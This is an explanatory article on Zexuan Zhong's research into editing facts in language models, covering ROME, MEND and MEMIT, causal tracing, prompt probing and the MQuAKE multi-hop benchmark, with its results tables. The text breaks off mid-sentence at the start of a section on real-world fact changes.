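# Zexuan Zhong on knowledge editing in language models and its failure on multi-hop questions

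## What is knowledge editing, and what has Zexuan Zhong worked on?

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts that a language model gives, without retraining the whole model. For example, suppose a model learned from text written while Boris Johnson was British Prime Minister, and a developer edits it to name Rishi Sunak instead. If a user then asks who is married to the British Prime Minister, the answer should no longer be Carrie Johnson. The developer didn't edit any facts about marriages, but the answer depends on who the Prime Minister is.

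Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) used that example in *MQuAKE* (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing), a test for edited models. Zexuan Zhong was then a PhD student at Princeton University and shares first authorship with Zhengxuan Wu of Stanford University. They found that models edited with the methods of the time could usually repeat a new fact but rarely answered questions that depended on it correctly.

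### What it means for a model to know a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set during training. The network has no table of facts where an engineer could look up "Prime Minister" and type a new name. Instead, training on many sentences adjusts the weights until the right continuations become likely. Zettlemoyer (2026) gives an example in *Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, a University of Washington lecture adapted from a tutorial that Zhong co-taught in 2023. The model is trained on the sentence "The capital city of Ontario is Toronto" and later has to complete "The capital city of Ontario is".

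Researchers measure a model's knowledge with the same kind of unfinished sentence. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They built a test called LAMA from such sentences and ranked the right word against every other word in a vocabulary of about 21,000. The definition covers only what the model outputs, not how it got there. Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on how the sentence is worded. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence by hand for each kind of fact and found that other wordings sometimes did better, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what the models know.

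This kind of knowledge goes out of date because the training text ends at some date and the weights don't change afterwards. Even the stock example of an update, Sunak, is out of date, since he left office in July 2024. Training again on newer text would fix this, but Zhong and colleagues note that retraining from scratch "is often not an option". An IBM newsletter article, Brodsky's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, puts the cost of training the largest models at millions of dollars per run. That is a loose figure from a vendor's news page, but it is enough to show that nobody would pay for a full run to correct one name.

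### Edits, and how researchers checked them

Research on knowledge editing usually represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o), such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). For each relation, researchers write a template that turns a subject into an unfinished sentence, here "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is ___". The model recalls the fact if its continuation matches the object.

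An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object. Zhong and colleagues write it as (s, r, o → o*), so the change of Prime Minister becomes (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). An editing method is a function that takes a model and a set of edits and returns an edited model. Most methods change some of the model's weights, but the definition also allows memory-based editing, which leaves the weights alone and stores the edits in an external list that the system consults for each question.

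Before 2023, researchers checked whether an edited model gave the new fact when asked directly, and whether it still did so when the question was paraphrased, since it might have learned only one wording. They also checked locality, meaning that the edit left unrelated knowledge unchanged. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) gives the example of an edit that sets the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to Boris Johnson. A paraphrase is "Who is the UK PM?", and a possible locality question is "What team does Messi play for?"

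Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the checks on 10,000 records, each holding a statement to edit, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. Their editing method, ROME, raised the score of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 22.2% to 99.8% on the first check, which tests the edited statements.

Locality is harder to test well, because the result depends on how closely the test question is related to the edit. Messi's team has so little to do with Downing Street that an edit could pass that test and still damage more closely related facts. Meng and colleagues therefore also built a benchmark called CounterFact. Its edits insert false facts, so the model cannot have already learned the new answer in training, and its locality questions ask about facts closely related to the edited one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language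 Models* (2023) gives an example in which an edit changes someone's native language to English, and the model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French". The same paper introduces a harsher test that puts the edited statement directly before the Montesquieu sentence, which makes the edit more likely to affect the answer.

The first two checks test the edited fact itself, and the locality check tests facts that should stay the same. None of them tests facts that should change as a consequence of the edit, such as who the Prime Minister's spouse is.

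Zhong and colleagues filled the gap with multi-hop questions, whose answers require chaining two or more facts. Each fact is one hop, and the object of one is the subject of the next, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). The question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" never names Johnson, the bridge entity that links the two hops. After the edit replaces Johnson with Sunak, the fact about Johnson's marriage is still true, but the answer depends on the fact about Sunak's marriage instead. The model may well have learned that fact in its original training, but it must use the edited fact to reach it.

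### Zhong's career

Zhong studied computer science at Peking University and then at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, receiving his degrees in 2017 and 2019, according to the conference-talk site Underline. He went on to a PhD at Princeton under Danqi Chen and received a J.P. Morgan PhD Fellowship in 2022, according to a later Underline biography. His own page, written in his fifth year at Princeton, lists internships at Microsoft Research Asia and, in the second half of 2023, at Meta.

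According to Chen's lab page, he finished in 2024 with a thesis titled "Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation and Conditional Computation". Retrieval augmentation means letting a model look up text in an outside collection. Conditional computation means running only some parts of a network for each input. His first job was at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. As of late September 2026, the same page listed him at Meta's TBD Lab.

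On his own page, Zhong says he is interested in getting knowledge out of language models, updating it, and supplementing it from outside. This interest began with a question about measurement. He also describes a separate interest in how models hold up under attack, which later led him to corpus poisoning, which means planting passages in a searched collection so that searches return them when they should not.

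### Does a tuned prompt reveal knowledge or supply it?

If a score from one hand-written sentence is only a lower bound, a better sentence might raise it. By 2021 other groups had used extra facts to look for better sentences. One group mined and paraphrased candidate sentences. Another used a system called AutoPrompt to search for the string of words that produced the most right answers, which could be gibberish. For the relation "position held", AutoPrompt chose a string containing the words "explorers voting municipal". Given that string, BERT, a widely used model that fills in missing words, answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

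Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, first extended the search for prompts and then asked whether its results could be trusted. (Zhong and Dan Friedman contributed equally.) Their method, OptiPrompt, does not require a prompt to consist of words. A language model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and OptiPrompt tunes such vectors directly. For each relation, the team took 800 training facts, held the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vectors step by step to raise the probability of the correct object. No training fact appeared in the test.

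The test covered 41 relations from LAMA. BERT filled 31.1% of the blanks correctly with hand-written prompts, 42.2% with AutoPrompt's and 48.6% with OptiPrompt's. The last score doesn't necessarily mean that BERT holds at least 48.6% of these facts.

Facts about different people and places aren't independent, although researchers had assumed they were. They expected that learning Dante was born in Florence would reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. In LAMA, 60% of the native languages are French, and 72% of the questions about continents have the answer Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues found that always guessing the most common object in the training facts scores 17.3% without a language model. A simple classifier that counts which words go with which answers scores 24.6%. It learns, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

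They then tuned prompts on a BERT with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any correct answer must come from the training facts through the prompt. With OptiPrompt, it reached 19.9% accuracy, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same slightly reduced test set. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers came from repeating the most common object.

AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the random network, but with the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common object more than 95% of the time. Small changes in wording could also skew the answers. Adding the word "a" to a hand-written prompt about people's positions raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

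To estimate how much of the 48.6% is knowledge, Zhong and colleagues split the test in two. The easy part contained the 10,546 facts that at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict, and the hard part contained the other 23,493. Subtracting the random network's score from the 48.6% could undercount BERT's knowledge, because BERT may know many facts that a good guesser would also get.

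| Prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt gains 34 points over hand-written prompts on the easy facts and about 9 on the hard ones. So the tuned prompts were supplying answers themselves, but they also seem to have drawn out some facts that the hand-written prompts missed. Zhong and colleagues caution that a hard fact might still be guessable from a pattern their three models didn't catch, and that the split can't show how BERT arrived at any particular answer.

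This matters for editing, which is also first checked with a fill-in sentence. A model can complete the sentence correctly for more than one reason, so a correct completion alone is weak evidence that it knows the fact in any fuller sense. When Zhong and his co-authors built MQuAKE, they kept to hand-written templates because they were not trying to draw out more knowledge.

### Keeping knowledge outside the weights

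Zhong's next project, *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation* (Zhong, Lei and Chen, 2022), presented TRIME, a method for training a language model to consult a memory. The memory is a long list of pairs, each holding a stretch of text and the word that followed it. When the model predicts the next word, a candidate gains probability if it followed similar stretches in the memory. Earlier systems added such a memory after training, whereas TRIME trains the model with a small memory built from the other examples it is processing at the same time.

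Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 18.70 to 15.37 on a standard Wikipedia dataset. Most of that drop comes from having a memory, since an older system that added one only after training reached 16.12.

The result more relevant to editing came from swapping the memory. The team took a model trained on Wikipedia and tested it on books. Its perplexity was 37.70 with a memory built from Wikipedia and 27.84 with one built from books, with no change to its weights. But the external memory made the model about ten times slower, and the largest model they tried had 247 million weights, when leading models of the time already had hundreds of billions.

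MQuAKE followed in 2023 and drew on both projects. It included a more precise test of recall and proposed a method that keeps edits in an outside list to address the failures it reported. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argued more broadly that models able to consult large outside collections should replace models that rely on their weights alone, partly because models without such access adapt poorly to new data.

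## How do editing methods write a new fact into a model's weights?

The four editing methods that Zhong and colleagues tested on MQuAKE change the model's weights, unlike Zhong's TRIME, which could swap its memory without changing them. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact. MEND uses a second network to turn a training step into a more targeted edit. ROME overwrites one association in one layer, and MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers.

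Each method adjusts the model's weights until the new object becomes the likely continuation of the fact's template sentence. The template sentence for the change of Prime Minister doesn't mention a spouse.

### The weights that editors change

The models in these experiments are transformers, the network design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 28.

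Each layer adds the outputs of two parts to a token's vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, passing its vector through a weight matrix, a simple non-linear function and a second weight matrix. (A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another.) Most editing methods change the feed-forward weights.

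GPT models process text from left to right, so the vector at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it, which matters for ROME.

### Fine-tuning on a single fact

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further. The training program computes a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the new answer, so the loss falls as that probability rises. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient to reduce the loss, and the program repeats the process until the new answer is likely.

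A model fine-tuned on a single sentence tends to overfit to it. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the false statement that Garth Knox is a native of Frankfurt, the model completed a sentence about his parents by repeating "Frankfurt" over and over.

*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) proposed limiting how far each weight can move from its original value. Training just one layer under this limit gave good accuracy on both changed and unchanged facts when few facts were changed. Zhong and colleagues used this single-layer method as their fine-tuning baseline.

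### MEND: a network that rewrites gradients

MEND, the method in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the same gradient for the new fact but passes it through small extra networks, called editors, that modify it. MEND then uses the modified gradient to change the weights in a single step.

A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, far too many for a small network to take in. But the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, which together have only 20,000 entries. Here u is the vector that enters the matrix, δ measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. An editor takes u and δ and outputs altered versions ũ and δ̃. The new weights are W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size that MEND also learns.

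The editors must be trained before use. For each training edit, the training program applies the edit and computes two losses. The first is low if the edited model gives the new answer to a paraphrase of the question. The second is low if the model's predictions stay the same on a randomly chosen input, which is probably unrelated to the edit. The program adjusts the editors to lower both losses, without changing the original model. Neither loss rewards the edited model for getting a consequence of the new fact right. *PropMEND* (2025), a later extension of the method, describes the structure of these losses as a major limitation.

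Training MEND's editors takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. Meng and colleagues report that each edit then takes around a tenth of a second, compared with about two seconds for ROME. However, the editors only suit the weights they trained on. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that each further edit moves the model away from those weights, so MEND gradually stops working.

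### Causal tracing: finding a place to write

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no practice edits, but it does need a layer to write to. Meng and colleagues chose one with causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same sentence:

1. GPT-2 XL processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every internal vector.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which hides the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
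3. They keep the noise but reset one internal vector to its recorded value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the answer depended on.

They repeated this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Resetting a single vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average.

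"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" found the expected large effects at the end of the sentence, where the model is about to answer, and a new one at the subject's last token. The effect at the subject's last token came mostly from the feed-forward layers. Restoring their contributions there recovered 6.6 points of the correct answer's probability, compared with 1.6 for attention.

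This pattern holds on average, but individual facts can depart from it. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than "Electric". The model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame".

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers turn a vector that identifies a subject into one that holds facts about it. Attention in later layers then carries those facts to the end of the sentence. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so editing one would be enough. They chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL.

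### The ROME update

ROME changes only W, the second feed-forward matrix in the chosen layer. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which each input vector k is a key and the product Wk is its value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME must give the Space Needle's key a new value while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

It first finds the key, k, by running the model on short random texts that each end with the subject's name and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. Averaging over these texts makes the key depend less on any one context.

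Next it uses gradient descent to find the new value, v, without changing any weights. This is a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if W output it at that token. The search also penalises any v that changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

Finally, ROME replaces W with a new matrix W':

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

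The term v − Wk is the difference between ROME's target value and the layer's current output. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a matrix that records how large their entries tend to be and which entries rise and fall together. It is computed without subtracting the mean, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles. The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix, and the bottom is a single number.

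The formula comes from a least-squares problem. Suppose W already fits the old keys and values as well as any matrix can. ROME finds the matrix W' that fits them with the smallest squared error, subject to W'k = v. Setting the derivative to zero gives (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ for some unknown column Λ, so W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into W'k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W' by any other key x shows what the edit does to it:

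W'x = Wx + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The number s is the share of the edit that x receives. It is 1 for k itself and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. The edit moves every value along the same line, v − Wk, by a distance that depends on s. Such a change is called rank-one.

### A small example

In a small example, keys and values have two entries each, and W and C are both the identity matrix [[1,0],[0,1]], which leaves any vector unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1,0), and the value that would produce the new answer is v = (0,1).

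Before the edit, Wk = (1,0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1,1). C⁻¹k is (1,0), and the denominator is 1. The update therefore adds [[−1,0],[1,0]] to W, which gives W' = [[0,0],[1,1]].

| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited subject | (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 |
| (0,1), perpendicular to it | (0,1) | (0,1) | 0 |
| (0.6,0.8), partly similar | (0.6,0.8) | (0,1.4) | 0.6 |

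ROME gives the subject exactly the target value and doesn't change the value for a key at right angles to k. But the value for the third key, which belongs to a subject nobody meant to edit, moved 60% as far as the edited one. The more another key resembles k, the more an edit changes its value.

The covariance C changes how much of the edit each key receives. If the two entries of a key usually rise and fall together, so that C = [[2,1],[1,2]], the share for (0.6,0.8) drops from 0.6 to 0.2 because that key resembles many others the layer processes. The share for (0,1) goes from 0 to −0.5. So C reduces the average disturbance over typical text, but it can increase the disturbance to a particular key.

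Meng and colleagues expected similar kinds of subjects to have similar keys, so CounterFact tests locality on subjects closely related to the edited one.

A second kind of spill-over occurs because the model reads from left to right. At the subject's last token, it hasn't yet processed the rest of the sentence, so the key is the same whether the words that follow are about the Space Needle's location or its designer. The layer outputs the new value in both cases.

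In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that edits of this type mostly tie the subject's last token to the new word. They used nine recent methods to edit models to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French. The edited models also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The formula makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because later layers process the word "not" and could have corrected for it.

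### MEMIT: many edits at once

ROME was a tool for studying how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) adapted it into MEMIT, which edits thousands at once. In GPT-J, MEMIT changes the fourth to ninth layers, where causal tracing had shown that the feed-forward parts matter.

For each new fact, MEMIT searches for the vector that the subject's last token should have at the end of this range. It then changes the layers in order, from lowest to highest, so that each supplies an equal part of the remaining gap between the current vector and the target. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap after each change.

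Within a layer, the matrix changes by

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R holds the differences between MEMIT's target values and the layer's current outputs. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update preserves old associations relative to storing new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, but ROME requires W'k = v exactly, while MEMIT only approximates it. In the small example, with C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT's formula would move the value for k only halfway, from (1,0) to (0.5,0.5). The third key would receive a share of 0.3 rather than 0.6. In a real model, the later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

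### What the original papers reported

The ROME paper tested single edits to GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact records. In the table, "new answer" is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the false new object a higher probability than the true one. "Reworded" is the same share for paraphrases. "Neighbours" is the share of questions about similar subjects for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

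| Method, one edit | New answer | Reworded | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning always wrote the new fact but ruined most neighbouring facts. Limiting how much the weights could change protected the neighbouring facts, but the model then often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded. Only ROME did well at both protecting neighbouring facts and handling reworded prompts.

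When Meng and colleagues trained MEND's editors on CounterFact for GPT-2 XL, MEND's score on reworded prompts rose to 97.0%, but its score for preserving facts about similar subjects fell to 5.5%. MEND trains its editors to preserve the model's outputs on randomly chosen inputs, which probably did little to teach them to leave closely related facts unchanged.

The team that designed ROME also designed CounterFact. In tests by MEND's own designers, MEND had succeeded in 88% of edits on GPT-J, against 80% for fine-tuning, and done less damage to the model's performance on general text.

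The measure of success is also lenient, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's top answer. Fifteen volunteers compared generated text and were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's output over limited fine-tuning's as more consistent with the new fact, but they rated ROME's somewhat less fluent.

The ROME paper reports that after an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model could combine an edit with what it already knew, but they had selected the example. When Zhong and colleagues measured something similar on GPT-J, no method got more than 8% of multi-hop questions right without chain-of-thought prompting.

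The MEMIT paper reported the same three scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits to one copy of GPT-J:

| Method, 10,000 edits | New answer | Reworded | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME made its edits one after another, and it worked well for up to 10 edits but was deteriorating by 32. Its scores of about 50% are no better than choosing between the two objects at random. MEND scored high on neighbours only because it had left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights scored well on new answers, but the model could no longer write coherent text.

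MEMIT kept the text fluent and had by far the best overall score, although its score on neighbours fell by about 10 points and it took 7.4 hours, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning. It also did best on 10,000 true facts from an older question-answering test, where the edited model recalled 96.7% of them.

MEMIT's result depends on making all the edits in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The score on neighbours fell steadily as edits accumulated, although the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

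### Does tracing show where to edit?

The ROME paper offered its editing success as support for the theory that facts are stored in the middle layers. Tracing had pointed to those layers, and edits there generalised best. But both results are averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether they agree for individual facts.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly through the model's layers. Many appeared to be stored outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The paper then used ROME to edit each fact at several different layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

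The strength of the tracing effect at a layer hardly predicted whether a ROME edit there would succeed, though edits should work better where the effect is strong if tracing shows where a fact is stored. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. A statistical model based only on the edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

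One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But the finding also held for other measures of success, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, MEMIT, and limited fine-tuning.

Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where knowing its location should help. Across these tasks, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The link was strongest in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even in that task, the choice of layer mattered far more.

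They still consider tracing useful for a different question, namely where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a sentence. Tracing also helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token. They tested short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

The result weakens the explanation of why ROME works more than it weakens the case for using it. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case an edit need not target the layer where training stored it. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that a change in one layer can override what the other layers contribute, but they did not test this. If they are right, a successful edit may leave the old fact in place elsewhere in the network and outweigh it when the model completes the edited sentence.

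## Do edited models use a new fact when they reason?

Edited models usually don't use a new fact when they reason, judging by MQuAKE, a test that Zhong and colleagues built, though the failure is less uniform than their summary suggests. MQuAKE has thousands of questions whose correct answers change after an edit.

### How Zhong and colleagues built the test

Zhong and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a free, volunteer-run database that stores facts as triples. They chose 37 relations, such as spouse, employer and capital, and drew chains of two, three or four linked facts. They set a few rules to keep the chains sensible. For example, a chain couldn't loop back on itself or use a relation twice, and a country could be an object only in the last two hops.

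They then tested GPT-J on every fact in every chain. Before each question, the model saw eight sample questions and answers about the same relation. For example, it saw who developed Telegram and who developed the PlayStation 2 before it had to say who developed SteamOS. They dropped any chain in which GPT-J missed a fact, so when the unedited model gets a question about a remaining chain wrong, the cause can't be a fact it never learned.

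Zhong and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the questions. They gave it 12 worked examples and the chain, with the later entities replaced by x1, x2 and so on. They asked for three wordings of a question that names only the first entity in the chain and whose answer is the last. Most of the published samples read naturally, but some are garbled. One is "In which city does the CEO of the company that developed watchOS hold citizenship?", with the expected answer Washington, D.C.

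The edits come in two sets. For the counterfactual set, Zhong and colleagues replaced one or more objects in a chain with false ones that fit the same relation, such as one city with another. They used 3,000 of the resulting 9,218 cases in their experiments. Of these, 1,135 have two hops, 1,136 have three and 729 have four, and each case has one to four edits.

The other set has 1,868 cases and uses facts that really changed in Wikidata between 2021 and 2023, such as a country's head of government. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), these cases are simpler, with a single edit each; 1,421 have two hops, 445 have three and only 2 have four.

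The MQuAKE results below come from the paper's September 2024 version, which corrected an error in the counterfactual cases.

### The WALL-E case

One counterfactual case concerns WALL-E, the 2008 Pixar film. The question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before any edit, the answer follows from three facts:

1. Andrew Stanton created WALL-E.
2. Stanton's employer is Pixar.
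3. Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville, California.

The case includes two edits. One changes WALL-E's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, the eighteenth-century Scottish engineer. The other moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow from Glasgow to Beijing. The new chain runs from WALL-E to Watt, to his employer, the University of Glasgow, and then to Beijing, so the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing.

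The link between Watt and the university is true and unedited, so the model has to recall it from its original training. The facts about Stanton and Pixar are also unedited, so a model that ignores the edit to WALL-E's creator can still follow the old chain to Emeryville without contradiction. A model that has learned both edits has to leave the old chain at its first step, recall the old fact about Watt, and then use the other edit.

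### Three measures of success

Zhong and colleagues write a test case as d = (E, Q, a, a\*, C, C\*). E is the set of edits, Q the three questions, a and a\* the answers before and after the edits, and C and C\* the corresponding chains of facts. The edited model is f\*, and t_r(s) is the question that the template for relation r makes from subject s. The three measures each give a score of 1 or 0, which they then average:

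- **Edit-wise success** is 1 for an edit (s, r, o → o\*) if f\*(t_r(s)) = o\*, meaning that the model gives the new object when asked directly.
- **Instance-wise accuracy** is 1 for a case if f\*(t_r(s)) gives the right object for every triple in C\*.
- **Multi-hop accuracy** is 1 for a case if f\*(q) = a\* for at least one question q in Q.

In the WALL-E case, edit-wise success measures whether the model gives the new answers about who created the film and where the University of Glasgow is. Instance-wise accuracy also requires the model to know who employed James Watt. Multi-hop accuracy requires the model to answer "Beijing" to at least one wording of the full question.

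Multi-hop accuracy is generous because a case counts as correct if the model answers any one of its three wordings correctly. A multi-hop accuracy of 7%, for instance, means the model answered between 2.3% and 7% of the individual questions correctly. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* therefore counts correct questions as well as correct cases.

The measure also ignores how the model reached its answer. *PokeMQA* (2023) proposed a stricter measure, hop-wise answering accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. This measure works only when the model writes out its intermediate answers. Zhong and colleagues' measure is lenient in both respects, so any bias in it should make edited models look better than they are.

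### Edited models recall the facts but miss the answer

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new object for 96.2% of the edited facts and recalled every fact in the new chain in 91.3% of cases. But it answered the multi-hop question correctly in only 7.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% before editing.

MEMIT's model correctly answered at most about 8% (7.0/91.3) of the cases in which it recalled every fact it needed. The true share may be lower, because some of the 7.0% may be cases where the model got the final answer right but missed a fact in the chain. So poor recall isn't the main cause of the failure.

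GPT-J did only slightly better after edits with MEND (8.0%) and ROME (7.4%). Fine-tuning scored 1.5%, but it often failed to store the new fact at all, so its score is weaker evidence about reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues also tested Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA and similar in size to GPT-J. Editing with MEMIT cut its multi-hop accuracy from 30.2% to 4.9%, a loss of about five sixths, similar to GPT-J's. Vicuna's accuracy before editing may have been lower than GPT-J's because Zhong and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J knew.

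The size of the drop after editing depends on the score before it. Unedited GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain but still missed 59.5% of the questions, so it was already poor at combining facts. Some of its right answers may also have been guesses. With chain-of-thought prompting (described below), it correctly answered 52.4% of the four-hop questions but only 39.5% of the two-hop ones, which would be strange if it worked through each chain one fact at a time.

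A likely reason is that long chains often end in a continent, a language or a famous capital, which are easy to guess. The answers to the sample four-hop questions are Asia, English and Washington, D.C. Such guesses are much less useful after a false edit, which may explain part of the drop from 40.5% to 7.0%, but could hardly explain most of it.

### Does it help to write out the steps?

Zhong and colleagues considered whether their prompt caused the failure. They tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write its intermediate steps before it answers. Their prompt included worked examples, one of which states that Plainfield Town Hall is in the United States, then that the capital of the United States is Washington, and then gives the answer.

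They write that this "helps slightly across all settings", which fits the corrected figures badly. The unedited model and the fine-tuned one scored marginally lower with chain-of-thought prompting, MEMIT rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, and ROME rose from 7.4% to 19.9%. Breaking the results down by the length of the chain shows where ROME's gain came from:

| GPT-J with chain-of-thought | All | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
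|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.5% | 39.5% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 11.7% | 11.3% | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| ROME | 19.9% | 37.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| MEMIT | 11.8% | 23.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% |

On two-hop questions, the model edited with ROME did almost as well as the unedited model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the methods "fail catastrophically". Two-hop questions make up 38% of the cases but account for about 71% of ROME's correct answers. MEMIT also kept more than half of the unedited model's score on them.

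On longer chains, however, ROME's score fell to a third of the unedited score at three hops and a seventh at four. Small errors that add up at each hop can't explain a drop that steep. ROME kept 94% of the unedited score over two hops, or about 97% per hop. At that rate it should have kept about 92% over three hops and 89% over four.

One possible explanation is that longer chains contain more edits. No two-hop case has more than two, while about three quarters of the four-hop cases have three or four. When Zhong and colleagues grouped the cases by number of edits instead, ROME scored 23.7% with one, 26.5% with two, 8.2% with three and 5.0% with four. The unedited model's score rose over the same groups, from 29.1% to 53.9%. But the cases with three or four edits also have long chains, so neither breakdown shows whether chain length or the number of edits lowered the edited model's score.

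MEND had low scores at every question length, with its highest on three-hop questions, although Zhong and colleagues state that every method did much better on two hops than on three or four.

### Facts that really changed

If ROME could handle two-hop questions in general, it should have done well on the set of real changes, where 76% of the cases have two hops and none has more than one edit. It did badly on them:

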